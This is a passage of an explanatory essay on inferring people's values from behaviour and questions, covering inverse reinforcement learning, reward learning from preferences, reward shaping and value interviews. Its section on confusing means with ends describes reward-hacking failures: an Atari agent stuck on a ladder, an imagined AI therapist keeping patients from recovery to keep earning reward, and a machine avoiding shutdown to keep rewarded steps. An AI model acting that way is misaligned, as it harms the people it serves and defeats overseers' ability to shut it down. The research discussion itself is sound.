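This statement covers the worst case without estimating how likely it is. Nobody seriously believes that Nora hates cake and always picks what she hates, but an observer needs a reason other than her behaviour to reject that account.

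### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often reject far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. If a planner and a reward function fit Nora, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three accounts of Nora is hardly longer than her policy, and is therefore about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. The first, for instance, consists of her policy and the instruction "give one point to whatever she does".

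A sensible friend's explanation would probably be longer. It might include her liking for cake, her wish to stay healthy, and her tendency to give in more easily after a bad night. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person would have to include the size of every effect like these. They only conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer, since nobody has formally defined one.

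Their argument about opposites does not need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the friend's explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it seeks what it used to avoid, the new explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour and is longer by little more than two minus signs. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish Nora from someone who wants the opposite of everything she wants and consistently fails to get it.

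Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the friend's explanation is a single character. But they would have to know which explanation was right before they could design that language.

### Assumptions the observer has to bring

Armstrong also posted an informal version of the argument on LessWrong, where some readers thought that a few obvious assumptions would solve the problem. One said that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to reject any account on which he wanted the opposite of what he did. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but replied that ruling out the vast number that remain would take much more information.

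Another reader suggested requiring the person's goals to be simple and the person to be good at achieving them. This would exclude all three versions of Nora, but the reader added that it tends to pick out simple *instrumental* goals. A shopkeeper who is good at making money would seem to want money for its own sake, because that is simpler to describe than his hopes for his daughters.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing beliefs "normative assumptions". These concern which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and an observer cannot get them from behaviour alone. The two researchers see this as an example of the gap between "is" and "ought", which they trace to Hume. The reader with the knife also relied on such an assumption when he took it for granted that people who avoid injury generally want to avoid it. Armstrong has since been working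 on a research plan for spelling these assumptions out.

Seeing a person's reasoning as well as their behaviour might help reveal what they ultimately want. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see her reasoning could check whether she had relied on the cards or on his manner. With a real brain, though, the observer would first have to work out which brain activity represented the cards and which represented winning, and would still need assumptions to do so.

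### Random slips

The most common normative assumption is noisy rationality, under which people usually choose what is best for them and make large mistakes less often than small ones. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value). When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the best option. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described a method of this type as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

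On this assumption, Nora must like cake. She would choose it only half the time if she were indifferent, and less often if she hated it.

Assuming noisy rationality gives the wrong answer when people keep making the same mistake. Suppose a man passes a donut shop on ten mornings, buys a donut on seven of them, and wishes each time that he hadn't. With β set to 1, the inferred value of a donut is ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points, higher than that of walking past, and the three mornings when he resisted count as mistakes. If he went on like this for a year, the extra data would strengthen the same conclusion.

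### The walk to the vegetarian cafe

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) replaced some of the random slips with common human failings. The people in its model can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They can also overvalue immediate rewards, because the model divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures their impatience. A person with a *k* of 1 values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so they take the $100. But they value $110 in 31 days at 3.44 and $100 in 30 days at 3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

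Only some of these people foresee that they will change their minds. On a simple map of a town, one walker sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the donut shop. The detour suggests that the second walker finds donuts tempting but would prefer not to eat them, which we couldn't learn by counting meals. The researchers' program uses a walker's route to calculate how likely many different combinations of tastes, beliefs and weaknesses are.

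In one of their experiments, 50 people saw a walker eat at the donut shop twice and take the detour to the cafe once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the participants thought the walker did. This is weak support for the program, because an even split is within the reported margin of error of 7 percentage points. But it suggests that people don't simply infer that a person most values what they choose most often.

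The method also makes its own normative assumption that the walker's real preference is the one they would have without impatience. That seems right for someone who makes a detour to avoid donuts. It is less obvious for Joe, whose regret about the cake may reflect what he really wants no better than his choice of it did. The preference for the cafe may also be interim, since the walker may eat there only to stay healthy.

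### Work since 2025

Recent researchers have mostly continued to assume some kind of planner and studied what follows. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, still describe the problem as "inherently ill-posed" and propose averaging over the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, a 2025 paper on faster methods, notes that if the assumed decision model is wrong, the learner can still find a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

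People who are still finding out what they like are a harder case. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. If an observer assumes only that her choices improve until she loses almost nothing on average, it can learn to predict a good choice for her, but it cannot reliably learn how much she values each option. The method that predicts a good choice assumes that she likes whatever she chose last, much like the account on which Nora loves everything she does. The observer can learn more if it assumes that her choices are noisily rational and that her estimates of what she likes become accurate. The second assumption is hard to justify for someone like Katherine, who wonders whether she wants another child.

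Large language models already learn from people's preferences between answers, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe as similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning. They could also supply normative assumptions, because novels, letters and advice columns are full of people explaining why other people do things. A model trained on such writing would probably infer that Nora likes cake and give little weight to the possibility that she is perfectly irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would still apply, since the assumptions would come from the writers. Those assumptions could also be wrong, since writers can be as mistaken about other people's reasons as the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies.

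### How well people read each other

People work out each other's aims all the time, which is the best reply to this pessimism. When a stranger with her arms full walks towards a door, others can see that she wants it opened, and they don't wonder whether she wants the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, so a machine could in principle use the same ones.

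Another of Evans and colleagues' experiments gives better evidence of such agreement. They told 120 people that a walker knew the town, and showed them earlier trips that suggested he preferred the vegetarian cafe. Most of the other explanations were reasonable, such as wanting variety or a long walk, but participants gave their highest ratings to the walker having given in to temptation or avoiding it. Participants agreed less in a further experiment, where they had no information about the walker's tastes or knowledge and explained the same kind of route in their own words. Some thought the walker didn't know about a nearer donut shop, some that the second shop had better donuts, and some that he couldn't resist.

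One of Armstrong's readers argued that people understand each other only across "small inferential gaps", because they mostly deal with others like themselves. That seems too strong, since a traveller in a foreign market can usually tell who is trying to sell him something, and he soon finds out whether he was right. But it is a fair warning about more distant goals, because someone who guesses what the seller ultimately wants from life may never find out whether the guess was correct.

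Behaviour can sometimes reveal an end that the person cannot name. Suppose Nora doesn't know why she likes the cake she eats for breakfast, but loses interest when the bakery changes to a better recipe. She eats the cake again when a friend bakes it the old way, and she happily eats an old-fashioned rice pudding that her grandmother also used to make. An observer who assumes only that Nora is fairly good at getting what she likes could reasonably guess that she wants to be reminded of her grandmother's kitchen. But the observer needs to see her in situations where the possible ends would lead to different choices, and these don't arise most mornings.

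Terminal values are harder to infer from behaviour when the person may be wrong about them. A woman who believes she wants to be a lawyer will study law, apply to law firms and turn down other work, whether or not she is right. Most people can recognise temptation, or a false belief that a closed restaurant is open, but they agree much less about how someone comes to mistake her own ends. One friend may say she loves the law, and another that she wants her father's approval. If she qualifies and is miserable, both friends can keep their explanations, because the first can blame the firm and the second can say she is unhappy that her father missed the ceremony.

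## What goes wrong when a learning system treats means as ends?

If Alice eats vegetables only for her health but her assistant concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook them more often instead of finding her a healthier ice cream. Alice misses some pleasant desserts but still eats well. One might think that treating means as ends is never much worse than this, because people choose means that lead somewhere good, and a machine that pursues the same means should act roughly as a sensible person would.

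Marklund and colleagues show that this reassuring argument fails in some environments. A machine that places even slight value on a means for its own sake may keep collecting it forever and never pursue the end it serves.

### Counting the future twice

Conflation means that a learned reward function contains some of the value function. Marklund and colleagues define it with a formula in which r is the person's true reward function, r̂ is the learned one, and V* is the value of each situation to someone who acts as well as possible from there on:

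c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

The number β is the degree of conflation. When β is 0, the learned reward matches the true reward, and when β is 1, it is pure value. The constants c > 0 and k only change the scale, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so they do not affect which plan earns the most per step.

Mixing value into reward leads to double counting, because value already includes the rewards to come. A machine that maximizes reward adds up the scores of all the situations it passes through. If the score for a plate of vegetables includes the good health that should follow, the machine counts that health once when Alice eats and again when she is healthy. It also counts the health again with the next plate, whether or not that plate does her any good.

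### A long wait for a thousand points

The main example has three situations: a common state, a means and an end. In the common state, the machine can try to move on, but it succeeds only occasionally, so it usually waits there for a long time. At the means, it can stay indefinitely or go straight to the end. It can't stay at the end and returns from there to the common state.

Suppose the wait in the common state averages 98 steps and gives no points, and the machine then spends one step in the means, which loses 1 point, and one in the end, which gives 1,000. A full round then averages 100 steps and gives 999 points, or 9.99 a step, which is the best the machine can do. The worst it can do is go to the means and stay there, losing a point at every step.

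Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it pays 50 for the means.

| Plan | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | (1,000 − 1) / 100 = 9.99 | (1,000 + 50) / 100 = 10.5 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 50 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward is still far higher for the end (1,000) than for the means (50). But a machine that collects the 1,000 must then wait about 98 steps for another chance, and it could collect 50 at each of those steps by staying at the means. It therefore stays there, which is the worst plan in the table by the person's own standard.

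With these numbers, staying looks best whenever the learned reward for the means is above 1,000 / 99, or about 10.1, so even 50 is more than enough.

To express this as a degree of conflation, we need the value of each situation. The rounds go on for ever, so the total reward would be infinite. Marklund and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the best average reward, here 9.99, from the reward at each step before adding up. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the means has a value of about 979 and the end about 990. These values are close because the end is only one step from the means. A learned reward made up of 98.8 per cent true reward and 1.2 per cent value would give about 10.8 for the means, which is enough to keep the machine there. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this effect if the reward for the end is large enough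 and the wait is long enough.

### How ordinary choices teach the wrong reward

A designer can make a system confuse means with ends by rewarding progress, but the confusion can also arise from data that accurately record people's choices. The usual method of learning from pairwise choices doesn't account for people looking ahead, as they do when they choose between two cars and consider how well each will age.

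Suppose Alice compares two clips that start in the same situation and end one step later in different ones. She judges each clip by the reward at the start plus the value of the situation where it ends. The starting reward is the same for both, so her odds of choosing one clip over the other depend only on the difference between the two final values. The learner's formula includes rewards but not values, so the learner can match her odds only by assigning the two final situations rewards that differ by that amount.

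Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, the learned rewards differ from one another exactly as the values do, provided the comparisons link all the situations, directly or through others. The degree of conflation is then 1, the highest possible. With longer clips, the learner recovers some mixture of reward and value.

In the three-state example, the learned rewards would be 0 for the common state, 979 for the means and 990 for the end. Staying at the means would appear to yield 979 a step, compared with about 20 for going round. With the same wait and method, the machine gets stuck even if the reward for the end is far below a thousand points, as long as it is above about 1.01, which barely offsets the penalty for the means.

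A real learner, with limited data, would see only that Alice always picks one clip over the other, and would probably underestimate the difference in reward between them. But it would still give the means a substantial reward and the end a somewhat larger one, so the machine would stay at the means.

The harm comes from treating the learned numbers as rewards and adding them up. Alice has made no mistake, and the numbers are correct as values. A machine that moved to whichever available situation had the highest number would go from the common state to the means and then to the end, as she wants.

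### Where a small error matters

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to the conflation of means and ends. First, some situations give a high reward, but the machine cannot visit them often. Second, the machine can often visit other situations that have a high value but whose own reward is well below average.

Alice's dinners don't obviously fit this description, because she can be healthy every day and eating vegetables helps keep her that way. An assistant that overrates vegetables therefore still gives her most of what she wants. The danger is greater when reaching the end stops the machine from getting more reward for the means.

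The researchers' most realistic example is an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may feel compelled to wash their hands repeatedly. In exposure therapy, a patient faces whatever triggers the urge and resists it, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. Suppose the AI's reward comes from choices between transcripts of professional therapists' sessions. The reward will probably include some credit for resisting for a minute, because that is a step towards a cure. But a cured patient no longer needs a therapist and so generates no more reward. The AI might therefore keep the patient repeating one-minute successes and never move on to longer ones.

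A company that saw this would presumably correct it. The system might then start treating another means as an end, which would also need correcting, so the researchers would prefer a general remedy. They apply the same reasoning to a machine whose owner wants it to shut down. If the machine earns reward for steps towards shutting down, it may stay on so that it can keep taking them.

Their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The therapist and shutdown examples show how the problem could arise, but not how often it does.

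### The agent on the ladder

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. The agents learned from recordings of expert play and from a reward function trained mainly on comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long.

In one of the games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video in which the agent climbs to the top rung and stays there. The learned reward was high during the climb, which suggests that it included some of the value of getting the key. The game has both properties they identify, since the agent can finish the level only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

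Ibarz and colleagues found this kind of failure in three games, where the learned reward rose while the true score collapsed. The failure persisted only when they froze the reward function and trained a new agent on it. If the comparisons continued during training, the judge could mark the useless behaviour as bad once it became common, and the reward function changed accordingly.

It is also uncertain whether the reward for climbing the ladder came from anyone's expectations. In most of the experiments, the judge was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points in the game, regardless of what might happen next. If this program supplied the comparisons for the ladder agent, the reward for climbing must have come from somewhere else. It may have come from a procedure, used in some of the experiments, that automatically ranked clips of expert play above clips of the agent's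 first attempts, since the experts presumably climbed the ladder more often.

The experiments with human judges are better evidence that people reward means. The judges were contractors instructed to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but they still tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. They presumably meant to help, but their preferences produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Human judges did clearly worse than the program in three games, though labelling errors were partly to blame in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They did better in one, *Beamrider*, probably because their hints about progress were useful there.

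### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers have good reasons to reward progress, because a machine rewarded only for reaching the goal may take a long time to get there even once. But rewarding progress safely is difficult. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to steer a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward for each approach without ever arriving.

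Potential-based shaping, which also came up with Hume's man and his morning run, solves this by charging the machine for lost progress. Each move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a situation's potential. We can use the values from the three-state example as potentials and ignore the discount rate γ:

- From the common state to the means: 979 − 0 = 979
- From the means to the end: 990 − 979 = 11
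- From the end to the common state: 0 − 990 = −990
- Staying at the means: 979 − 979 = 0

The bonuses for a full round add up to zero, so going round still earns 9.99 a step and staying at the means still loses 1. The bonuses come from the same numbers that trapped the machine when it treated them as rewards. Conflation rewards a machine for being somewhere promising, whereas shaping gives it a bonus for getting there and takes the bonus back when it leaves.

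The cancellation works on any path, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that only γ^T Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation) remains after T steps. If the process never ends, γ^T Φ(last situation) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every plan from the same starting point then loses the same amount, Φ(first situation), so the best plan doesn't change.

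If a task can end, the potential must also be zero wherever it ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Otherwise the machine could finish somewhere with a high potential and keep the bonus.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the best plans. They also showed that, apart from a change of scale, no other bonus for individual steps is guaranteed to preserve them in every environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement of the result. With discounting, individual steps around a loop can still earn a bonus, but no plan does better overall by looping.

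### Learning the shortfall from the best choice

A reward function learned from people's choices might have this cancellation built in, depending on how people judge clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people judge a clip mainly by how far it falls short of the best possible result. In their example, two clips each last two steps and lose a point at every step, so both have a total reward of −2. But one clip follows the best route and the other falls four points short of it, and most viewers would surely prefer the first.

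The *advantage* of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the best action available. The best action therefore has an advantage of 0, and every worse one has a negative advantage. At the means in the three-state example, moving on has an advantage of 0. Staying for a step has an advantage of −10.99, because it loses a point and forgoes the average of 9.99.

If people judge clips this way, the standard method learns advantages but uses them as if they were rewards. Knox and colleagues show that this leaves the best plans unchanged when the learned advantages are exact. In that case, it is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the true value function as the potential.

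Small errors can undo this. Suppose stepping away from an exit and back wastes two points, so the advantages of the two steps add up to −2. If every learned score is 1.5 too high, the detour earns a point, and the machine can repeat it forever and never leave. If the scores are all too low, the machine may rush to finish a task it should continue. Comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a uniform error like this, because it changes both totals by the same amount.

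To see how much this mattered, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds, using simulated choices. They compared a machine that treated the learned scores as rewards with one that just took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 tests, so the mistake was usually harmless in these worlds. In 73 of the 75, whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total correctly predicted which machine would do better.

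The researchers use the same idea to explain why the method worked so well for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers trained these systems to give a high-scoring reply to the latest message, not to maximize the total score over the whole conversation. Picking the reply with the highest advantage is the right policy if the advantages are correct. This is less reassuring for systems that use learned scores to plan over many steps, and the researchers warn against relying on the standard method there.

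### Separating wants from expectations

Another remedy is for the learner to account for people looking ahead. A chess player who cares only about winning will usually prefer, of two game clips, the one in which her opponent loses a queen. The learner should not conclude that she enjoys capturing queens. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains that her reward function should give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

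Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose scoring each clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the rewards in the clip plus the future reward that the person expects after it:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here V(s_T) is the person's own estimate of the last situation's value, and it may be wrong. The learner estimates r and V together from the person's choices, then gives the machine only r. The value the person places on capturing the queen should end up in V.

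Clips that end in the same situation are especially useful, because the person expects the same future after each one, so those expectations don't affect the choice. Hume's man could compare a run and a morning in bed that both leave him in poor health. He will tend to choose the morning in bed if he runs only for his health, and the run if he likes running for itself.

The theorem behind the proposal depends on two assumptions, which Marklund and Van Roy call axioms. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences between whole futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine following it. They imagine that future based on their beliefs about how the world works, which may be mistaken.

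Given these assumptions, some pair of r and V accounts for all the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair, r alone ranks whole futures as the person does. False beliefs can shift r only by the same amount in every situation, which doesn't change the ranking.

That last step also requires the person to expect the same long-run mix of situations whatever happens in a clip, so that the clip has only temporary effects. This is reasonable for a game that players will start again, or for one day's meals. It is much less reasonable for Katherine's decision about a second child.

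Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls. The other thought the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the opposite side, so gave a high value to every corner. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the goal scores 1 and the worst square scores 0.

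That is a lot of choices for 25 squares, partly because the program learned about each square separately. Ibarz and colleagues requested at most 6,800 comparisons for an entire Atari game. Learning was slower when the choices depended more on expectations, and faster when both clips ended in the same place. The simulated people also followed the assumed formula exactly, which real people will not.

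The method still works if people ignore the future, because the learner can set V to zero. It fails if they judge by advantage and have false beliefs. Someone who thinks the grid wraps round may approve of a robot that walks into the left-hand wall to reach treasure on the right. The learner would then treat walking into the wall as something she likes for its own sake. So whether the method works depends on how people judge clips, which the simulations cannot show.

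### From one value to another

A machine could also try to learn *why* a person wants something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody can demonstrate everything they care about. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would not want one in his own bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and other things that people generally value.

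His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding for her. That would be wrong, and would give the observer no reason to expect her to avoid a friend who has flu. An observer who understood that she wanted to stay well could predict both choices.

The proposed formula gives an outcome o its own reward plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

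V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with respect to x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it does not. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0. She thinks vaccination lowers her risk of flu from 0.3 to 0.1, and a sore arm costs her 2 points:

- With the vaccine: (0.1 × −100) + (0.9 × 0) = −10
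- Without it: (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 0) = −30
- Impact: −10 − (−30) = 20
- Value of being vaccinated: −2 + 20 = 18

If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would fall to 0, leaving only the sore arm. This is the same calculation that made penicillin worth 0.6 to the brother, plus a term for any value the means has in itself.

In the formula, V(x) already includes the consequences of x. If flu would make Miriam miss work, the −100 covers the missed work, and listing it again as a separate effect of the vaccine would count it twice. The three-state machine stays at the means because of the same double counting.

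Inferring what a person will see as worth doing from their goals and beliefs is more secure than inferring their goals from what they do. If we know that Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine works, we can expect her to see some point in having it. But if we know only that she had it, we can't tell whether she wanted to avoid flu, satisfy an employer or stop her mother worrying. De Font-Reaulx suggests using what we already know about a person's beliefs and values to weigh such explanations, as earlier models do when they infer wants from actions. The paper does not test how well a machine could do this.

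### If the person is wrong about the ends

Both remedies can allow for mistakes about means. The man who wrongly believes that his tonic cures colds would put that belief into V. If he compared two clips ending in the same recovery, one with the tonic and one without, he would have no reason to prefer the tonic unless he liked it. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the mistake would appear as a false probability, which a machine could replace with an accurate one. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should then act on the corrected value. His example is a smoker who thinks smoking hardly affects his health and would quit if he knew otherwise.

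People can also misdescribe their ends while choosing well. The woman who says she plays in a string quartet to keep her mind sharp might compare an evening of music with an evening of mental exercises that leaves her just as sharp. If she picks the music, the bootstrapped method will correctly give playing a reward of its own, because it relies on her choices and not her explanation. A machine that inferred her values from what she said would suggest the exercises, and would correct its mistake only if it detected that she never did them.

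Neither remedy helps much when the mistake affects the choices themselves. Someone who has thought of running as "good for me" for thirty years may prefer the clip with the run even when both clips end in the same poor health, because he has stopped asking what running is for. The learner would then count running as an end because the man himself has confused the means with the end.

The woman who believes that she wants to be a lawyer presents the same problem. If she is shown two careers that bring the same income and the same approval from her father, she may choose law because she sincerely thinks she wants it for its own sake. The bootstrapped method would then record law as one of her ends. It has a term for her possibly false expectations about what will happen, but no separate term for her beliefs about what she wants.

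## Does asking people tell more than watching them?

Alice's assistant could ask her whether she likes vegetables instead of guessing from her dinners. She knows how they taste to her, and a one-sentence answer could rule out explanations that years of watching her eat would leave open. Someone could also ask Hume's man today whether he would still run if it did nothing for his health, without waiting for his circumstances to change.

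A person may not know what they ultimately want. In experiments on choice blindness, people defended choices they had never made. People also form some preferences only as they answer. Researchers have tried to address these problems by asking better questions.

### Ranking eighteen ends

In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), the social psychologist Milton Rokeach described a questionnaire that lists ends and means separately. One list has 18 "terminal" values, such as freedom, wisdom, family security and a comfortable life. The other has 18 "instrumental" values, such as being honest, ambitious or obedient. People rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. When about 1,400 American adults did this in 1968, men and women both ranked "a world at peace" first, then family security and freedom.

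The rankings are fairly stable. When students repeated the exercise a few weeks later, the typical correlation between their two rankings was a little under 0.8 for the terminal list and a little over 0.7 for the instrumental one, where 1 means an identical order. But people can give the same answer twice without knowing why they hold a value, and the questionnaire includes no questions about their reasons.

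Rokeach's two lists also don't quite match terminal and interim values in the sense used here. He called a value terminal if it described a state of affairs and instrumental if it described a way of behaving. Mill's honest woman values honesty for its own sake, yet "honest" is on the instrumental list. If someone wants a comfortable life only to impress his brother, that value is interim, even though it is on the terminal list.

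In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), Shalom Schwartz tested whether the division mattered, using ratings of 56 values by people in 20 countries. He found that the values the same people tended to rate alike shared a theme. "Politeness", which he had listed as an end, went with "obedient", which he had listed as a way of acting, because both are about conforming. Which list a value was on made no real difference. This is a good reason to distrust the lists, but it doesn't show that people treat their own means and ends alike, because the lists didn't separate those.

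### Would it matter if nothing came of it?

In the talk *Intrinsic Values*, the mathematician and entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg (2018) asks about ends more directly. He suggests checking whether you would still value a thing if it caused nothing else. Money fails this test for most people, who would lose interest in banknotes if hyperinflation made them worthless. The test is harder to apply to gold coins, because you might remember that you can't spend them but still imagine melting them into a statue of yourself, in which case you want the statue.

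Greenberg also compares pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, everybody in the first world has 30 units of happiness because a machine convinces them every second that they are winning a Nobel Prize, while everybody in the second has 29.9 units and mostly accurate beliefs. A person who cared only about happiness would choose the first world, so choosing the second suggests that they also value something else, probably the truth. Greenberg keeps the gap tiny because people who valued truth might still choose the first world if the second were miserable.

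But someone who picks the second world may be worried about the machine breaking down, in which case they value accurate beliefs partly as a means to lasting happiness. The example is supposed to exclude that worry, but the gold coins show how easily people bring such considerations back in without noticing.

Greenberg also turned the idea into a questionnaire with 60 possible values. For each one, people said whether they did not value it, valued it only for what it led to, or would value it even if they got nothing else from it. Clearer Thinking (2018), a website he founded, reported results from 215 people who had answered at least two of three quiz questions correctly and given a reasonable definition of intrinsic value. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the data because the respondents seemed not to understand the concept.

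In Greenberg's American sample, 74 per cent said they valued their own happiness intrinsically, 63 per cent said the same of being loved, and 62 per cent of being trusted. About a quarter did not count their own happiness as an end. Either Hume and Mill were wrong about those people, or those people misunderstood the question despite the quiz. Being trusted is also very useful, and some of the 62 per cent may have failed to imagine it without its advantages.

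Clearer Thinking warns that the answers are only correlated with what people really value, and gives no figures for how many would answer the same way a month later. The sample was also unusual, because more than two thirds of the 215 respondents identified at least partly with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Its members may have thought about intrinsic value more than most people. A value learner couldn't exclude the three in ten people who found the question confusing, since it would have to help them too.

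Greenberg admits that he misjudged his own values. As a young man he thought that, apart from himself and the people close to him, he cared only about the happiness and suffering of conscious beings. After more reflection, he decided that he also cared about people believing true things and about not doing great harm along the way. He adds that thought experiments can *change* a person's values by exposing inconsistencies. If so, taking the test once may change the answer a person gives the second time.

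### From potato chips to self-esteem

Market researchers have a method much closer to Hume's questions. In laddering, an interviewer starts from a product that someone prefers and keeps asking "why is that important to you?" Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman gave an example in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (1988). A woman who preferred flavoured potato chips produced this ladder:

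1. The chips are flavoured.
2. They have a strong taste.
3. She eats less of them.
4. She doesn't get fat.
5. She has a better figure.
6. She has more self-esteem.

A ranking of values would have included self-esteem but not its connection to chips. The ladder shows how she thinks one leads to the other, so an assistant with access to it could suggest other snacks that are hard to overeat.

A polite person who is asked "why?" five times will usually give five answers, and she may make up some that had nothing to do with her shopping. Klaus and Suzanne Grunert raised this problem in *Measuring Subjective Meaning Structures by the Laddering Method* (1995), noting that an interviewer who presses for more can end up with links that the person would never normally use. Robert Neimeyer and colleagues found some support for the method in *Snakes Versus Ladders* (2001), where answers higher up the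 ladder tended to concern more general, existential matters. But we would expect the same pattern from someone improvising, because the easiest reply to another "why?" is something more general.

Repeating the interview would show whether the ladder was stable, though a stable ladder could be a well-practised story. Asking strangers to complete it might reveal more. Most could probably get from "eats less" to "self-esteem" without having met her, just as outsiders gave the same explanations as the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. Her ladder may still be right, but an interviewer who could have guessed it beforehand hasn't learned much about her in particular.

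### Letting a machine ask

Language models have greatly reduced the work of conducting a good interview. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* that someone who says they like reading about tennis may want to follow the professional game or improve their own serve. A system might take a long time to learn which from clicks on tennis articles, but it could find out by asking one question.

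GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. It then used the conversation to predict each person's answers to new cases. When it gave a 0.8 probability that someone would say yes, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they did not. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples instead. The study had 388 participants in all.

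The interviews beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the researchers also considered how quickly the predictions improved. Not all of these differences were statistically significant. Most people found being questioned no harder than writing, and the researchers saw no sign that the questions had shifted people's later judgments. In the email task, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. This may have been chance, but some people also contradicted themselves. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

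We can predict someone's answers without knowing what they ultimately value. One participant thought he could justify stealing bread to feed his family, but not to get back at the company that made it. His answer helps predict what he will say about other thefts, but it doesn't show whether he values honesty in itself or dislikes the consequences of dishonesty.

Longer interviews have a similar limit. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then used the transcripts to predict their answers to a large social survey. The predictions matched about 69 per cent of the answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their earlier answers. The predictions are impressive for a two-hour interview, and newer models could presumably do better,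 but even a perfect score would mean only that a model can predict what people say.

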